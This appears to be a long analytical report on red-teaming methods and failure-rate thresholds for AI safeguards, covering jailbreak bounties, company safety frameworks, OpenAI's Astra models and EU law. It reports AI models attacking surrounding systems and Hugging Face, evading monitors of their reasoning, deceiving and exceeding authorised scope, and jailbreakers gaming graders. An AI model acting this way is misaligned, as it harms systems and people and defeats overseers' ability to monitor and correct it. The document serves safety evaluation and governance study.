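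The 495 participants submitted 200 reports and won $7,400 of the $10,000 available. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at CSET, won the prize for the best single report and describes the event in CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*. He mentions a claim on the card that the model would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups. If the claim were true, a random sample of 20 such questions would produce four or more failures less than 2% of the time, so four failures would be good evidence against it.

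But participants looked for questions that would make the model fail, rather than drawing them at random, and almost any model will do worse than its average on such questions. Shea-Blymyer asks whether a refusal rate of 90% on toxic questions about left-handed people would justify a change to the card. The 95% figure isn't enough to decide this unless the card also defines the mix of questions it applies to.

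A written standard didn't prevent disputes. Many participants began by submitting single prompts that had produced something harmful, and the judges rejected these because an isolated failure didn't contradict the card. To keep people interested, the judges introduced a $50 prize for interesting single prompts and a $500 prize for systematic failures. Participants then produced so many $50 jailbreaks that the judges stopped paying for them at the end of the first day. One security engineer was frustrated by the early rejections and again by the later change, but went on to earn $2,350.

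The organisers had published a criterion without deciding how much evidence a report needed. Shea-Blymyer submitted eight prompts that reliably made OLMo give false legal information, and learned only afterwards that he needed 20. The judges also struggled to decide which answers were harmful, because some were dangerous only if the user had bad intentions, and others were illegal or taboo in one country but acceptable in another.

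McGregor and colleagues helped run the event, and staff from OLMo's own safety programme sat on the judging panel. The organisers had also made the card's claims "intentionally lofty and unachievable" to give participants something to attack. The number of violations is therefore weak evidence of how safe OLMo was for its time. The event is better evidence that a documented standard gets testers to collect data instead of single examples, and that the standard has to specify how much data is needed.

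### Anthropic's bounty, with a rule for success

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) reports a bounty with a more exact criterion. Anthropic had built classifiers that check both a user's messages and the model's answers. To test whether they would stop universal jailbreaks (methods that work on nearly every question in a dangerous field), it offered up to $15,000 per report to people who could get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats.

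A language model graded the answers against a list of key details from the answers of a model without safeguards. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least half the unguarded model's average. A jailbreak counted as universal only if it succeeded on all ten questions.

About 183 people actively participated, spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and submitted 113 reports. No report succeeded on all ten questions, and nine reports succeeded on more than six. Under a stricter criterion, which required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report succeeded on more than five. Anthropic paid for answers with half that detail, so participants had little reason to seek more, which makes the stricter result less reassuring.

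If each participant counts as one independent campaign, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1.6% on the chance that a similar participant would succeed. The bounty's published rule defined success for one attacker, but Sharma and colleagues don't give a threshold for how many successful attackers would be too many.

Several results still needed interpretation. One report appeared to succeed on all ten questions, but Anthropic traced this success to a fault that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues attributed the fault to the deployment, not the classifier. That is fair in a test of the classifier, but a test of the whole system should count it as a failure because the participant received the text.

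The most successful participants mostly exploited the grading instead of defeating the classifiers. Very long answers, for example, could earn points through length alone. The questions also varied greatly in difficulty, with over 30 successful reports on the easiest and only four on the hardest. Because participants had to answer all ten, the outcome depended heavily on a few questions.

The tested prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Anthropic's chat service, which would fail any reasonable limit on wrongful refusals. For a later version, the researchers first set numerical limits on wrongful refusals, then chose the classifier settings that blocked the most attacks within those limits. They also graded automated attacks on that version by a different rule, under which an answer could count as a success even if it covered only a quarter of the topics in the unguarded model's answer,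 so the success rates from the two tests aren't directly comparable.

### The same rule in a public demonstration

In February 2025, Anthropic opened a model with safeguards to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people took part, and that nobody got past all eight levels in the first five days but four people did in the last two. If the demonstration had closed after five days, it would have ended without anyone passing all eight levels, so it mattered that Anthropic had announced the closing date at the start.

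The number of successes then depended on what counted as "universal". The Decoder's *Jailbreak update* (2025) quotes Anthropic's Jan Leike as announcing on 9 February that someone had broken through all eight levels but that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak. Four days later, Anthropic ruled that one of the four participants had found one. It called another jailbreak borderline, partly because the participant had to supply parts of an answer. It ruled that the other two jailbreaks didn't meet the contest guidelines, although they had produced detailed answers to all eight questions.

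There were one, two or four successes, depending on the definition. The narrow definition makes sense if the main danger is a method that many amateurs could reuse, but four is the better count if the danger is one determined person who obtains all the answers. Anthropic paid all four, for a total of $55,000.

The automatic grader also refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and Anthropic estimated that 0.26% would have had a different outcome after a corrected run. The company regraded the submissions of the two participants who had stopped one level short. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on improved classifiers, largely keeps the earlier bounty's protocol, with eight questions and grading against an unguarded model. A stable protocol makes it easier to compare one generation of safeguards with the next.

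### The case against a fixed standard

Critics of fixing the standard first can argue that nobody can write a rule against a failure they haven't imagined. AI Village's *Generative Red Team 3* calls this the "discovery problem" and mentions someone who evaded an AI system by wearing a cardboard box. New attacks also appear after a model's release. Feffer and colleagues found that red teaming had revealed harmful behaviour in all six of their cases that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

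The 2023 event produced a finding of this kind. Its organisers reported that ordinary users can accidentally mislead a model by mentioning their preferences or personal details, because the model may then give the answer they want to hear instead of an accurate one. None of the 21 challenges asked participants to look for this.

Red teamers also often find problems before any policy covers them. OLMo's model card didn't mention legal advice when the 2024 event began. Shea-Blymyer remembered a lawyer who had got into trouble for using ChatGPT for research, and he showed that OLMo would readily summarise laws that didn't exist. The institute then changed the card to exclude legal advice. If the judges had accepted only violations of explicit claims, they would have rejected this report, which won the top prize.

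A threshold can also reward the wrong behaviour. Tech Coalition's *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI* warns against rewarding companies that report the fewest failures, since the aim is to get them to find and fix risks. A company that needs a low failure rate can hire a weak red team, choose easy prompts or delete a clause from its product specification. Testers paid to meet a fixed target may ignore everything else. In Anthropic's bounty, participants had less reason to report a way to get dangerous answers outside the ten questions than to report progress on those questions.

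Some red-teaming exercises don't need a failure-rate threshold. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) discusses public participation as a way to make people aware of how AI systems might fail and to bring in the concerns of their communities. A threshold wouldn't help with either purpose.

The objection about discovery is very strong, but the one about gaming is weaker. A company without a threshold can also hire a weak red team and then call any result a success. A published threshold at least gives outsiders something to check that claim against.

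A search with defined targets can still be productive. Gray Swan (2025) reports a month-long challenge that specified 44 harmful behaviours by AI agents. Participants made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and succeeded 62,000 times. They had plenty of freedom in how to produce the behaviours, but the challenge wasn't designed to find harmful behaviours that weren't on the list.

As another partial answer, McGregor and colleagues suggest that a developer list the uses it supports and treat all others as outside the model's intended scope, instead of adding prohibitions one at a time as problems appear. Legal advice would then have been out of scope from the beginning unless the institute had chosen to support it. People can see from such a list which uses the developer has tested, though it can't stop them from misusing the model.

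### Exploring first and confirming on fresh tests

Supporters of thresholds can accept most of these objections if they separate exploratory from confirmatory red teaming. The pharmacy chain would first search broadly, without a pass mark, and use the findings to repair the chatbot and write its policy and failure criterion. It would then record the criterion, threshold, number of trials and attempt budget before having a second team test the chatbot with prompts not used in the search.

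The prompts have to be fresh because a search picks out prompts that failed unusually often by chance. Suppose the first team tries 1,000 prompts ten times each, and every prompt has a 1% chance of producing a failure on each try. About four prompts will fail at least twice, and the team will report failure rates of 20% or more for them. In a new test, the same four prompts will fail about 1% of the time.

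Reusing prompts after a repair causes the opposite error. If the developers train the chatbot to refuse those four prompts and then test it on them, it will pass, although its failure rate on the other 996 may not have changed.

The threshold depends less on the search than the criterion does. Before anyone tests the chatbot, the chain can decide how many injuries or wrong doses it will tolerate. Exploration may improve its estimates of how often customers ask for doses or how serious a wrong answer would be. Those estimates affect the acceptable failure rate, but the chatbot's own performance shouldn't.

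Accepting this reply means dropping the claim that the policy and threshold must come before all red teaming. They must still come before a confirmatory test, but exploratory red teaming can usefully happen first. Testers doing that exploration still need a few rules, such as whom to tell about a dangerous finding and who can take the system offline.

Even when the threshold is fixed first, a pass covers only the failures named in the criterion. During the confirmatory test, the pharmacy's chatbot might tell a customer to take a dangerous dose of cough syrup, which its policy on prescription medicines doesn't prohibit. It would be absurd to release the chatbot just because it technically passed. The chain must be able to stop the release over a danger it didn't foresee, and if it then rewrites the criterion, it needs another fresh test.

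Two stages take more work than one, especially when each trial is a campaign by a skilled person. A 1% threshold would require 299 such campaigns without a success. Anthropic's bounty had about 183 active participants over two months, and a company that changes its safeguards after such a test would have to recruit participants again.

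## Thresholds in company safety frameworks, law and standards

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy for managing catastrophic risks from its most capable AI models. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Most of these commitments are voluntary, but a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of them into law.

Under a typical framework, a company describes a dangerous ability in advance (the capability threshold) and tests whether a new model has it. If it does, the company adds safeguards and releases the model only if they are good enough. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists other common parts, including conditions for halting development, a timetable for evaluations and a commitment not to underestimate what a model can do.

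Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, describe an "if-then" relationship between the test and the safeguard. It needs one measurable sign of how dangerous the model is and another of how well the safeguards work. In an invented example, if a model completes 7 of 10 practice attacks on a company network, an attacker with 100 tries must have at most a 1% chance of getting past its safeguards. The 7 out of 10 is a measurable capability threshold, and the 1% is a failure-rate threshold that a red team can test.

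OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (PF) is less exact about safeguards. Under it, the company doesn't release a model that reaches the High level of a dangerous ability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. A model that reaches the Critical level also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, recommends which safeguards to use. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), a critic objected that the sections on safeguards generally give no level of assurance, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment".

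### Whether a test could settle the companies' thresholds

In January 2026, Jackson and colleagues compared the companies' thresholds for cyberattacks. Several mention zero-day exploits, which use flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

| Framework | Threshold | Words a tester has to interpret |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework v2, Critical level | With no human help, the model can find unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and write working exploits for them, or it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal. | "many", "hardened" |
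| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy v2.2 | The model can "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks". | "significantly", "sophisticated" |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework v3.0 | The model provides "sufficient uplift with high-impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". | "sufficient", "severe" |

Anthropic has since replaced the version quoted here. None of the three thresholds contains a number.

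Of the company thresholds, OpenAI's comes closest to being one that a test can settle. Testers can give a model a well-protected system and see whether it produces a working exploit without human help. But if it breaks into 3 systems out of 20, testers could reasonably disagree about whether 3 is "many". If it breaks into none of the 20, and the systems are a random sample of the relevant kind, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%.

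Anthropic's threshold depends on whether a model "enhances" an attack, so testers must compare what the attacker could do with and without the model. An uplift study could measure the difference, but someone would still have to decide how large an improvement is significant. Testing the model alone can't show whether it meets Google DeepMind's threshold, because that threshold depends on expected harm, which depends partly on how many people would attempt such attacks and how well their targets can defend themselves.

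Some companies have written more measurable thresholds. One set by the AI company Magic includes a fall of at least 90% in an expert attacker's cost of finding new zero-days or breaking critical infrastructure. A tester could check for that fall if the original cost were known. Magic also describes a scenario in which a talented computer science student who spends three months and $1 million has a "substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure, but "substantial chance" is again vague. Meta describes specific scenarios, such as a model that finds and exploits flaws that would take expert teams a month or more to find. At the time of the comparison, xAI relied on a basic refusal policy for cyber risks, and Cohere, Naver and Nvidia had acknowledged those risks without setting a threshold.

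### How OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains the procedure in more detail. The company published it in May 2026 to show how it meets California's law on advanced AI and the EU's code of practice. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the older Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach.

The newer document defines severe harm partly in numbers. It covers foreseeable and material risks, including the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Those figures describe only severity, so to derive an acceptable failure rate, a company would also need to state the highest annual probability of such an incident it would accept. Accepting one chance in a hundred would lead to a very different failure rate from accepting one in a million.

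Before release, OpenAI runs automated tests and checks whether the scores reach "levels of performance that have been pre-determined" to indicate that a model may have crossed a threshold. The framework's descriptions of the risk levels don't include these numbers. The tests are meant mainly to help rule out a dangerous ability when the score is low, and a high score doesn't prove that the model has it. OpenAI then considers other evidence, such as red teaming by experts and evaluations by outside organisations, and makes a "holistic judgment".

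It makes sense to leave room for judgement, because a rule based only on test scores would pass a model whose dangerous abilities went undetected. Bengio and colleagues report that this can happen because models have become more likely to detect that they are being tested and to exploit loopholes in the tests. OpenAI treats a single measurement of ability as a lower bound, because better tools or prompts might draw out more. It also says that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out. This is cautious in the same way as using an upper confidence bound for a failure rate.

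The same discretion could also let a company dismiss an alarming score by deciding that the test was flawed, and outsiders who don't know the predetermined level couldn't tell. A company could reduce this problem by allowing judgement to make the outcome stricter but never more lenient. Any score above the level would trigger the safeguards, and the experts could also demand them for a model that scored below it. This would cause some false alarms, which the company could correct with a new test whose pass mark it had fixed in advance.

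OpenAI's middle risk level for biology and chemistry concerns how much a model helps a novice create a known threat, compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. Fixing the year keeps the baseline from gradually shifting as newer tools appear. OpenAI calls most of its levels for loss of control "exploratory" and has none yet for harmful manipulation, which it thinks is often better addressed by monitoring models after release.

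### How the frameworks scored in December 2025

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI assessed 12 companies' safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company and criterion, they published a score, supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice among its competitors on every criterion would have scored 54%, which Stelling and colleagues call the peer ceiling.

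| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

Setting thresholds is part of risk analysis and evaluation, the area with the lowest ceiling on scores. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Copying competitors would help less here than in governance. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, but some methods for analysing the risks of advanced AI may not exist yet.

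Most companies also scored close to zero on commitments to look for unknown risks, so the frameworks were weak on exploratory red teaming as well as on the limits that confirmatory red teaming needs.

Many important commitments left the company free to decide later. Frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for actions as serious as pausing development, and often did not make clear who had the final decision. The median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was 0%, and seven of the 12 companies scored 0% on involving internal auditors.

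Stelling and colleagues scored what the documents promised, which may differ from what the companies do, so these percentages don't measure how safe the companies are. They checked whether a commitment was present more than how good it was, and they acknowledge that the scoring involved subjective judgement. One of them, Siméon Campos, was also lead author of the proposal they took their criteria from. A company with strict but unpublished numerical limits would have scored badly, but outsiders couldn't have checked whether it stayed within them. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks are more useful for improving a company's own practice than for holding it to account.

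California's law could make company safety frameworks even vaguer unless regulators also require precision. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company risks less by promising "appropriate" safeguards, which it can nearly always claim to have provided, than by promising to keep a failure rate below 1%, which it can plainly fail to do.

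### GPT-6 Astra reaches the Critical level

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a forthcoming model, Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on internal tests and expert assessments. It used the definition of Critical from the April 2025 framework, so it had set the threshold in words about 16 months earlier.

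The framework had also outlined what should follow. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, linked the need for stronger safeguards both to Astra and to an incident in which other OpenAI models had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI had stopped some training for two weeks and was rewriting the Preparedness Framework as its models approached or crossed the thresholds. Experience may well justify the changes, but a company that revises its rules just as they begin to constrain it should publish the old and new versions side by side, so that readers can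 see which requirements it relaxed.

OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate expert-led assessments, it also compromised a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

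OpenAI still had to interpret its own definition. It described one hardened browser and one hardened operating system in the expert assessments, and it didn't explain how many systems would count as "many". It based its conclusion on all the evidence together. The vagueness did little harm in this case because OpenAI chose the stricter interpretation, but another company with the same evidence and definition could have argued that two systems aren't many and avoided the extra safeguards.

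OpenAI also applied two standards of proof. In August, it acted because it couldn't show that Astra was below the threshold, and in September because it believed Astra was above it. The first standard is better for deciding when to add safeguards because the company doesn't have to wait for proof of danger, but it requires tests that can still rule the ability out. Once a model scores 100% on a benchmark, the benchmark can't measure how much further the model's ability extends.

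### What OpenAI measured before releasing Astra

The release decision depended on whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI concluded that they did. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests on cyber requests, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave the models very hard tasks in a simulated environment and checked whether they would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the work. With no production safeguards, Sol tried to attack those systems in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

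These are large improvements, but the 1 September announcement doesn't give a refusal rate Astra had to reach or a rate of attempted attacks that would have stopped the release. A comparison with the previous model can't show that either model is safe enough, especially when the newer one can do more damage with each failure.

The failure rate also depends on whether one counts single requests or whole attack campaigns. Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of the jailbreak requests. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker with ten attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. The real figure would be lower if the failures were concentrated on a few requests, and OpenAI also uses classifiers and monitoring to stop attacks that get past the model. To judge the release, a reader would need the success rate of whole campaigns against the complete system.

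The finding of no attempted attacks is also hard to interpret because the announcement omits the number of tests. If there were no attempts in 50 independent tests, the usual 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of attempted attacks would be about 6%, and with 500 tests it would be about 0.6%.

OpenAI released the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) with the model on 3 September. Six days later, the company revised the card to explain how the test of attempted attacks related to the model's training and to the Hugging Face incident. It also added a warning that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. The warning is sound, but customers would have benefited from having it on the day of release.

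The card does follow several good practices for measuring failure rates. It gives confidence intervals for tests with a fixed set of jailbreaks. Half the prompts came from an automated attacker that OpenAI hadn't used to create training data, which makes it less likely that Astra had just learned to refuse those particular attacks. In another test, the attackers adapted their approach over several messages, and OpenAI reports how results changed with the number of attempts allowed. Astra passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of an attacker's *n* attempts. A company could easily turn this measure into a threshold by choosing the number of attempts and a maximum failure rate before the test.

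Other results would make poor thresholds. OpenAI built one set of benchmarks from difficult conversations that its existing models had handled badly, so the error rates don't represent ordinary use. It also changes its policies, judges and data, and warns that readers generally shouldn't compare scores from different system cards. A 95% pass mark set for one model could therefore be easier or harder for the next model to reach. A company that keeps updating its tests has to set the pass mark for each version before running it, or test the old and new models on the same version.

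The card reports one change for the worse. Astra was better than Sol at controlling the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read, and it sometimes evaded those monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI regards monitoring as a second layer of protection behind the model's own good behaviour, which it says has improved. It released Astra, extended the monitoring to outside customers who give the model access to tools, and promised to keep investigating. The card's overview doesn't state how much worse monitoring could become before OpenAI would hold a model back.

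The UK AI Security Institute reported that Astra, tested with its cyber classifiers off, carried out unrequested simulated attacks in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. OpenAI's own test had ranked the two models in the opposite order. Both results may be correct, because the tests put the models in different situations. But OpenAI had not specified an unacceptable rate for such attacks in either of its announcements about Astra's cyber abilities, so there was no agreed limit to judge the 29.2% against.

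### GPT-6.1 Astra, the model OpenAI held back

At the end of September, OpenAI decided not to release Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what work it had done (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model had shown more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor in internal tests.

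The decision shows that test results can stop a release, which hadn't happened in any of the six older red-teaming exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied. It also shows that a company can enforce a standard it hasn't published as a number, and an internal standard can still protect users.

Outsiders, however, can't tell how far the model fell short. If OpenAI later releases a revised version, they won't know from these statements whether the model improved or the company lowered its standard. Jain also described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness" (giving up when a task becomes difficult). GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. Separate limits on scope violations and laziness, as with harmful answers and wrongful refusals, would prevent a gain on one measure from hiding a failure on the other.

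OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a stricter process that now uses safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system's risk is acceptable. A model must pass one safety review before employees can use it outside research and another before public release. At each stage, reviewers consider whether the combined protections are sufficient for what the model can do and what it can access. The Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Separate reviews make it harder to postpone every difficult question until the release date. Reviewers could make "sufficient" easier to check by recording before each stage which results would prevent the model from advancing.

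### Anthropic's thresholds and its rewritten policy

Anthropic faced a similar decision about chemical and biological weapons. Before releasing Claude Opus 5.5, it had defined two thresholds, CB-1 and the more demanding CB-2, which concerns help with novel weapons. It then had to decide whether the model had reached each one. In the model's system card, released in September 2026, the company treats CB-1 as reached and CB-2 as not reached.

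The two conclusions need different evidence. A company can treat CB-1 as reached while still in doubt, because that is the cautious choice. Concluding that a model hasn't reached CB-2 is riskier, because the company may then leave out safeguards the model needs. Failed attempts support that conclusion only if a positive control has shown that the test can detect the ability.

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones may set the pace.

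That argument has some force, since a pause by one company doesn't stop the others from building the same dangerous ability. But the new condition depends on how far ahead Anthropic is, which no test of its model can measure. Stelling and colleagues, who had scored Anthropic's previous framework highest in their assessment, had warned two months earlier that companies could collectively weaken their standards if each measured its risk against its competitors. They had also found earlier revisions that weakened commitments without a clear justification, and noted that readers can't easily tell reasonable adaptation from retreat unless a company publishes a log of its changes and the reasons for them.

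### European law on thresholds set in advance

Article 9(8) of the EU AI Act requires something close to a confirmatory test for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Before putting such a system on the market, its provider must test it against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's intended purpose. For example, the metric could be the share of qualified applicants the system wrongly rejects, and the threshold could be a maximum of 2%. "Prior" means the provider must choose both before the test.

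The article doesn't set the number, which is sensible for a law that covers many kinds of product, and it doesn't set a confidence level either. Suppose a provider tests its screening system on ten qualified applicants and the system rejects none of them. The observed rate of wrongful rejection is 0%, below the 2% threshold, but at 95% confidence the true rate could be as high as 26%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 2%, the provider would need to test 149 qualified applicants with no wrongful rejections. A careful provider would include the confidence level and the definition of "qualified" in the threshold.

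The EU's requirements for high-risk AI systems were due to apply mainly from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety laws. One reason was the slow progress of harmonised standards, the technical documents that give companies a recognised way to comply with the law. These standards could specify how to choose a threshold and how much testing it requires. Without them, each provider has to work this out for itself.

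General-purpose models such as Astra fall under a different part of the Act. Their developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice. Stelling and colleagues explain that signatories must give the EU AI Office a safety framework that meets specified criteria for managing risk. The code asks companies to define measurable levels of risk and explain how they decide whether a model's risk is acceptable.

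OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* partly for this purpose. Under the framework, OpenAI compares each model with the risk levels described above, allows a safety margin, and doesn't release a model whose remaining risk exceeds an acceptable level. It also documents why it considers the risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate that justification. If OpenAI recorded such a condition as a number, for example a failure rate in live traffic above 1 in 100,000, it would know when it had to reconsider. The framework describes its cyber levels as measurable but defines them in words, so two evaluators could place the same model at different levels. The AI Office will decide how much precision the code requires.

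### Standards that put the criteria first

Under established risk management standards, organisations should also set criteria early. Ziosi and colleagues describe the process in ISO 31000, an international standard for managing risk in any kind of organisation. During planning, an organisation decides what it is trying to achieve and how much risk it can accept. It then identifies and analyses the risks and compares the results with those criteria. ISO/IEC Guide 51, a related guide for safety standards, also covers safety goals and risk criteria. One such goal might be that no single failure causes loss of life.

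The UK AI Security Institute's principles for evaluating safeguards follow a similar order. A developer begins by stating what its safeguards must achieve, then plans them, collects evidence that they work, and explains why the evidence is sufficient. Someone who disagrees with the conclusion can dispute either the requirement or the evidence.

Ziosi and colleagues describe risk management as iterative, so an organisation that sets its criteria first can still revise them when it discovers a new danger.

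The planning stage is unusually difficult for general-purpose AI because the criteria depend on what people will use the system for. NIST, the US standards agency, asks organisations in its AI Risk Management Framework to specify a system's purpose, the people it affects and the setting it will operate in. A pharmacy can answer those questions about its chatbot fairly easily, but the developer of the underlying model can't list everything its customers will build, and the model's abilities change with the prompts and tools they give it. Ziosi and colleagues write that methods for anticipating misuse of such systems are still immature, and that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse them. They add that most AI standards predate general-purpose models and were written for systems with narrower uses.
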